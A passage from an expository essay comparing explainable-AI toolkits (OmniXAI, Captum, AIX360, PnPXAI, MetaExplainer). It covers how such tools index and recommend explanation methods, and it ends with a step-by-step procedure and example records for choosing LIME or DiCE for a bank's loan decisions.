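LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactuals each appear under at least three data types, and the repetition is useful because the entries differ in what they need from the user. OmniXAI's SHAP accepts any model for tables, only neural networks built in PyTorch or TensorFlow for images, and only transformers for text. SHAP is model-agnostic in theory, but some versions a user can install are not. A hospital that sees only the scores from its vendor's model can't run OmniXAI's SHAP on its scans, and an index with a single entry for SHAP could easily omit that restriction.

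Captum, a library for PyTorch networks, groups methods by what gets a score and what the score explains.

| Group | What gets a score | What the score explains |
|---|---|---|
| Primary attribution | Each input feature | The model's output |
| Layer attribution | Each unit in a chosen layer | The model's output |
| Neuron attribution | Each input feature | The activation of one chosen neuron |

Integrated gradients has a version in each group. An engineer who suspects that one neuron reacts to the printed labels on scans can go straight to neuron attribution. The bank's boosted trees have no layers or neurons, so this grouping is of little use to the bank.

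AI Explainability 360 (AIX360), an IBM toolkit, comes with a tree of questions for choosing a method, described in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019). The user first decides whether they want a fixed explanation or one they can question further. They then choose whether to explain the data or the model, and whether to explain one output or the whole model. After that, they choose whether the model should be readable in itself or explained afterwards, and pick a form of explanation, such as similar cases or features. The data type appears only as a tag on the methods at the ends of the branches.

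Arya and colleagues show how three people at a bank would use the tree to choose a method. The last column below adds what would happen if the bank's model consisted of boosted trees.

| Person | Last choices in the tree | Suggested method | On boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer checking an approval | One output, post-hoc, similar cases | ProtoDash, which picks similar past applicants | Works, because it selects from the data |
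| Refused applicant | One output, post-hoc, features | CEM, which looks for features that would change the decision | Probably fails, because the toolkit lists it as needing the model's internals |
| Executive | Whole model, post-hoc, surrogate | ProfWeight, which uses a neural network to train a simpler model | Fails, because there is no neural network |

The tree separates these readers well, whereas a grid of data types would put them all in the column for tables. But the tree doesn't include a question about what kind of model the bank has, and two of its three suggestions depend on that. For the executive, Arya and colleagues also mention BRCG, which learns a short set of rules and could learn them from the boosted trees' outputs.

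The tree also doesn't narrow the choice enough for the applicant. Saliency maps, LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals are all on the applicant's branch, although a list of scores and a counterfactual are answers to different questions. Methods on this branch can also perform very differently. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a company that used a model to sort written complaints into a few hundred categories. Experts judged about 80% of CEM's explanations of misclassified complaints reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier method that resembled LIME. They were judging how sensible the explanations looked, not whether they matched the model.

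The toolkit's programmers grouped the methods in the code by stage of building a model instead of following the tree. The code therefore classifies ProtoDash as a way to explain data, although the loan officer reaches it by asking about the model.

OmniXAI's documentation compares the library with its competitors in a grid organized by data type, but the grid omits some of what AIX360 can do. It lists contrastive explanations, the kind CEM produces, only under images, and it has no entry for AIX360 under text. Yet Arya and colleagues used CEM on loan applications and complaints.

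An index also needs someone to maintain it. When Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, checked OmniXAI's code in April 2025, the last change was dated 23 July 2024. OpenTrain, which tracks code for research papers, lists a later change on 2 June 2026, so somebody is still working on the library, although a change can be as small as a corrected typo. According to PyPI's *OmniXAI*, the library's page on the main site for Python packages, the newest feature is an experimental explainer that sends results from SHAP and MACE to ChatGPT to get an explanation in words. The list of methods includes none for explaining a generative language model like the one behind the bank's assistant.

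Arya and colleagues counted 26,218 downloads of AIX360 by September 2021 and planned to add four more methods by the end of that year. The LF AI & Data Foundation, an open-source organisation, had accepted the toolkit as a project in 2020.

### A tool that inspects the model

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PnPXAI*, built a tool that works out which methods will run. A detector identifies the model's architecture, and a recommender looks it up, together with the data type, in this table:

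| Methods | Data types | Architectures |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, KernelSHAP | Tables, images, text, time series | Any neural network, decision trees |
| Gradient, gradient times input, FullGrad, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, integrated gradients, LRP, RAP | Images, text, time series | Any neural network |
| Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM | Images, time series | Convolutional networks |
| Attention rollout, transformer attribution | Images, text | Transformers |

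If *D* is the set of data types in the input and *a* is the architecture, the tool in effect suggests every method *m* that supports both:

$$\{m : D\subseteq D_m \text{ and } a\in A_m\}$$

where *D<sub>m</sub>* and *A<sub>m</sub>* are the data types and architectures listed for *m*. Kim and colleagues give the example of a ResNet50 network that answers questions about images, so the input contains both an image and a text. Grad-CAM drops out because the table doesn't list it for text, and attention rollout because ResNet50 isn't a transformer. The tool suggests nine methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, integrated gradients, LRP and RAP (a relative of LRP). By the table it should suggest ten. FullGrad is in the same position as SmoothGrad and VarGrad but is missing from the list.

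All the methods in the table return feature importance, so the explanation type is already fixed when PnPXAI chooses an algorithm. It would never offer the refused applicant a counterfactual. The table also records only whether a method runs, not how well it explains the model. A hospital with a convolutional network would find Guided Grad-CAM among its options, although that method's maps barely change when the network's weights are randomized.

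PnPXAI then tunes each method. It tries a grid of settings on the user's data and keeps the ones that score best on a chosen metric:

$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in H}\ \text{metric}(E_h)$$

Here *H* is the set of settings and *E<sub>h</sub>* is the explanation that setting *h* produces. The default metric, ABPC, is meant to measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model, and it doesn't need a correct answer drawn by a person. The paper's citation for ABPC leads to an article about demographic parity, a fairness measure, so a user should check the definition in the code before relying on the metric.

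Kim and colleagues tested the tuning on a network that labels slices of CT scans as "tumor" or "normal". They measured accuracy as the share of each map's total score that fell inside the liver, using outlines drawn by medical institutions. If the scores add up to 50 across the slice and 35 of that lies inside the liver, the accuracy is 0.7. A second measure used only the locations of the highest scores. Tuning raised both measures for most methods, and by a large amount for LIME and KernelSHAP. Kim and colleagues conclude that the most important setting for these two is how the image is divided into superpixels. The hospital could use this result directly, because a poor choice of superpixels can make a suitable method look useless.

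The outlines include healthy liver as well as tumour because the network might recognise a tumour from the shape of the surrounding tissue. So a map that highlighted only healthy liver would score perfectly. As with the box test for saliency maps, a correct map would score badly if the network relied on something outside the outline.

PnPXAI's table lists only LIME and KernelSHAP as compatible with tabular data. Yet in another test, Kim and colleagues used both, along with integrated gradients and LRP, on tabular data. An eight-layer neural network used 79 features to predict whether patients in intensive care would develop acute kidney injury within seven days. All four methods ranked features related to creatinine and kidney filtration rate, which doctors use to detect the condition, among the top five.

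The test is a better guide here than the table. Integrated gradients needs a network with gradients, and LRP needs layers, but neither needs image or text input. OmniXAI lists integrated gradients for tabular data too. The table most likely treats "tabular data" as if it meant "decision trees", but its architecture column already excludes gradient methods for trees. In the test, LIME and integrated gradients were best at picking out the known markers and had the highest ABPC scores, so a hospital that followed the table would miss one of the two best methods.

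Kim and colleagues demonstrated the tool on photographs and surveyed 31 developers and researchers from five graduate groups and one company. Of the tool's four main features, participants were most satisfied with the automatic suggestions, rating them 4.13 out of 5, and also ranked them as the most important. Of the 27 who had used explanation methods before, 48.1% said it was difficult to find and apply one, 51.9% found explanations difficult to understand, and 70% found them difficult to trust. A good recommender mainly helps with the first of these complaints, which was the least common. The survey didn't compare the tool with another or test whether people ended up with better explanations.

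### One place or several labels

A strict tree puts each method in one place, while an index built from facets, or independent labels, gives a method every label that fits.

Suppose an index covers three data types, four explanation types and two levels of access (outputs only, or the model's internals as well). A tree that branches on all three properties has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 end points. LIME works on tables, images and text, so the tree's developers would have to list it at three end points, or users with two of those data types would not find it. A faceted index would instead tag each method with labels from a set of only nine, and LIME would get five: the three data types, feature importance, and outputs only.

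BRCG shows the same problem in AIX360. It can be used on its own as a readable model or trained on another model's outputs as a surrogate. If a strict tree listed it only among the readable models, an executive who had reached the surrogate branch would miss it.

Trees are better for people who don't know the field. To use a search page with nine boxes, they have to know what "outputs only" means and why it matters, while a tree can replace the term with a question, such as "Can you see inside the model, or only its scores?" But a question at the wrong point is harmful, because someone who answers it wrongly may never see the right method.

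Speith proposes a taxonomy to supply the labels, a database to store them, and a decision tree to lead people to an entry. He would make the database freely searchable and sortable, so a psychologist could start from the kind of result a method produces and an engineer from how it works. The tree's first question might be whether the system already exists or is still being designed. The same question could appear on different branches, and the same method in several places. He also suggests separate trees for different fields, since some methods may be unsuitable where lives are at stake.

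Speith's "feature relevance" label, under "result", would cause trouble for the refused applicant because it covers both counterfactuals and the concept-attribution method TCAV. Speith recognises that the two mean quite different things and suggests adding subcategories. Anyone advising an applicant needs counterfactuals to have their own label.

An index like this can have too many labels. Sokol and Flach proposed more than thirty for describing a method, and Speith objects that with so many, a reader loses the overview a taxonomy is supposed to give, though he adds that they meant their list as a fact sheet, not a taxonomy. Thirty yes-or-no labels allow over a billion combinations, almost all of which would be empty in a collection of a few hundred methods, while ten well-chosen labels already allow 1,024.

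The objection applies only to what a reader sees at first, since a database can store more labels than it displays. The search page could show six labels and leave the rest for the method's own page. A more practical limit is that someone has to fill in the labels correctly. For 300 methods, thirty labels mean 9,000 entries. If 2% are wrong, the database contains 180 errors, and one wrong entry about the access a method needs can lead a hospital to choose a method it can't run.

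New labels can also confuse the people who invent them. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) use three labels to describe what an application needs. "Source" records whether the explanation comes from the model's own decision process or from an outside observer. "Depth" separates explanations of how the model used its input from those that also cover how training produced the model. "Scope" separates justifying particular decisions from teaching people how the model behaves in general. Sheh and Monteath swap depth and scope when they apply the labels to legal compliance.

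The idea of depth is still useful. An applicant who asks why a missed payment takes off 0.6 points wants to know how training led to that number, which a list of feature scores doesn't explain. An index that doesn't label methods by depth would present the list as a complete answer.

### Starting from the question

A user may know none of these labels but can usually say what they want to find out. Arya and colleagues describe a financial institution that set four questions for its models. These models included boosted trees and neural networks, and used tables, images and text as inputs.

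| Question | Methods in AIX360 |
|---|---|
| Which features matter most to the model in general? | BRCG, GLRM, ProfWeight |
| Which features drove this decision? | LIME, SHAP |
| Which small changes would alter this decision? | CEM, CEM-MAF |
| Do similar inputs get the same decision? | ProtoDash |

The same questions made sense for every data type, which is a strong reason to start with them. AIX360 could answer all four, but Arya and colleagues say that the toolkit had inspired some of the questions, so the case can't show that it covers what people would ask if they had never seen it.

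Liao, Gruen and Miller's question bank, published in 2020, also began with existing explanation methods. They worked out which questions those methods could answer, such as why, why not and what if, and then extended the list through interviews with 20 design practitioners. Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2025), in *MetaExplainer*, cite this work and automate the step from question to method:

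1. A language model reads the user's question and picks an explanation type. It also extracts conditions such as age.
2. The program looks up which methods produce that explanation type and which accept the user's data type.
3. It runs a method that fits.
4. A language model turns the result into a written answer.

The design treats explanation type and data type as separate facets. If *t*(*q*) is the explanation type for question *q*, and *d* is the data type, the candidates are

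$$G_1\big(t(q)\big)\cap G_2(d)$$

where *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the two look-up tables. A "what if" question leads to DiCE, for example, and a request for the reasons behind a prediction leads to a rule method called RuleXAI. Adding a method for images would require new entries in the tables but no new structure.

The tool's results are much weaker than its design. Chari and colleagues tested it on just one small table, the Pima dataset, which records medical data for 768 women, including whether they had diabetes. The tool had an F1 score of only 59.06% for turning questions into a form the program could use. The paper's summary reports 70% faithfulness for the model explanations, but that figure is for SHAP's scores. The written answers that users read had a faithfulness of 25%.

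This can go wrong, as in one of the paper's examples, where a user asks about a diabetes prediction for a 55-year-old man with a body mass index (BMI) of 18. The answer gives two rules, that a BMI of up to 32.25 means label 0 (no diabetes) and a BMI above 37.05 means label 1 (diabetes). For this patient the rules predict no diabetes, so they can't explain a prediction that he has it. The most useful thing to tell the user would have been that the dataset contains no men.

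Twenty students and researchers who work with AI tried the system. Only a third said they were confident in it or would like to use it for decisions, even though Chari and colleagues counted neutral answers as positive. Starting from the question still seems right, but a bank should let a person confirm which explanation type fits the question, and should check every written answer against the method's output.

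Zhong's framework, GFGE, has a rule that would help with the written answers. A language model that words an explanation may use only claims already on record. If it produces a new claim, someone has to find evidence for it before the reader sees it. GFGE describes what a chosen method did, but doesn't choose the method. For each claim, it records the source, the operation that produced it, the earlier claims it relies on, and its scope, assumptions and limitations.

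So far only Zhong has applied this scheme, and the main test covered three recent methods. Nobody has checked whether a second person would fill in the records the same way. The format is still worth borrowing because it has a place to record missing evidence. If a counterfactual comes with a complete search log but no evidence that the applicant could make the change, GFGE keeps that gap marked as unresolved.

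### A procedure for choosing

The bank, the hospital and the comment-screening firm can all choose a method in the following order.

1. **Question and recipient.** Write down what the person wants to know and any law that applies. The bank's applicant and its risk officer part ways here, before anyone has mentioned an algorithm.
2. **Data type.** Record the form of the input, including mixtures such as a form with a scanned payslip. Decide what counts as one feature and what "absent" will mean.
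3. **Explanation type.** Choose the form that answers the question. "What would have had to be different?" calls for a counterfactual, and "What counted against me?" for feature importance or a rule.
4. **Access to the model.** Find out whether you have outputs only, gradients, or all the internals, and what kind of model it is. Boosted trees rule out gradient methods, and a vendor that returns only scores rules out Grad-CAM.
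5. **Algorithm and its known failures.** Compare the methods that remain by how they get their information. Look up where each is known to fail and whether you can afford the number of model runs.
6. **Test.** Check the explanation on your own model with a measure that suits its type. If possible, also check whether the intended readers can use it.

A method's entry in an index should have a label for each of these steps. Here are the entries for LIME and for DiCE, which searches for several counterfactuals at once.

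| Step | LIME | DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Question and recipient | Which features pushed this output up or down? For analysts, or for others after rewording | What would have had to be different? For the person affected |
| Data type | Tables, images, text | Tables |
| Explanation type | Feature importance | Counterfactual |
| Access | Outputs only | Outputs only, plus a list of features that may change |
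| Algorithm | Alters the input at random and fits a linear model | Searches for small, varied changes that reverse the decision |
| Known failures | Scores depend on the ranges or superpixels, and can differ between runs | May suggest impossible changes, or hide discrimination if race is held fixed |
| Test | How well the linear model fits, and whether a second run agrees | Run each result through the real model, and compare it with real applications |

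The bank can use the data type and access labels to rule out methods that won't run, and the question and explanation type to rule out methods that would run but answer a different question. It needs the algorithm label to know which failures to look for and why a second method agrees with the first, though that label doesn't rule out any methods by itself.

An entry like this describes a method in general. Once the bank has produced an explanation, it also needs a record of that particular one. Take applicant 4 again, who has an income of 3 (in units of 10,000), one missed payment and a score of 0.6, when approval requires 1.0. If "absent" means the average applicant, LIME's linear fit gives the same scores as the Shapley values did. With Zhong's fields, the records might look like this:

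| Field | LIME | DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Income lowered the score by 0.4 and the missed payment by 0.3 | With an income of 4 and no other change, the bank would have approved |
| Source | The model's scores for altered copies of the application | The model's score of 1.0 for the altered application |
| Operation | Linear fit to those scores | Search, then a run through the bank's real model |
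| Earlier claims it relies on | The average applicant has an income of 4 and 0.5 missed payments | Approval requires a score of 1.0 |
| Scope | Applicant 4 only | Applicant 4 only |
| Assumptions | The average applicant is a fair comparison | Income can rise while everything else stays the same |
| Limitations | Compared with someone who only just passes, income could get a positive score | Leaves out the missed payment |
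| Unresolved | Whether the applicant understands the scores | Whether the applicant can earn that much |

The clerk writing the letter can see from these records that it should also say who the applicant is being compared with and that the missed payment counted too.

The records also show which steps to repeat when something changes. If the bank replaces its boosted trees with a neural network, the question, data type and explanation type stay the same, so it can restart at step 4. The bank can then use gradients, but it has to produce and test every claim about an applicant again. If the law changes, the bank has to go back to step 1, even though the model is the same.
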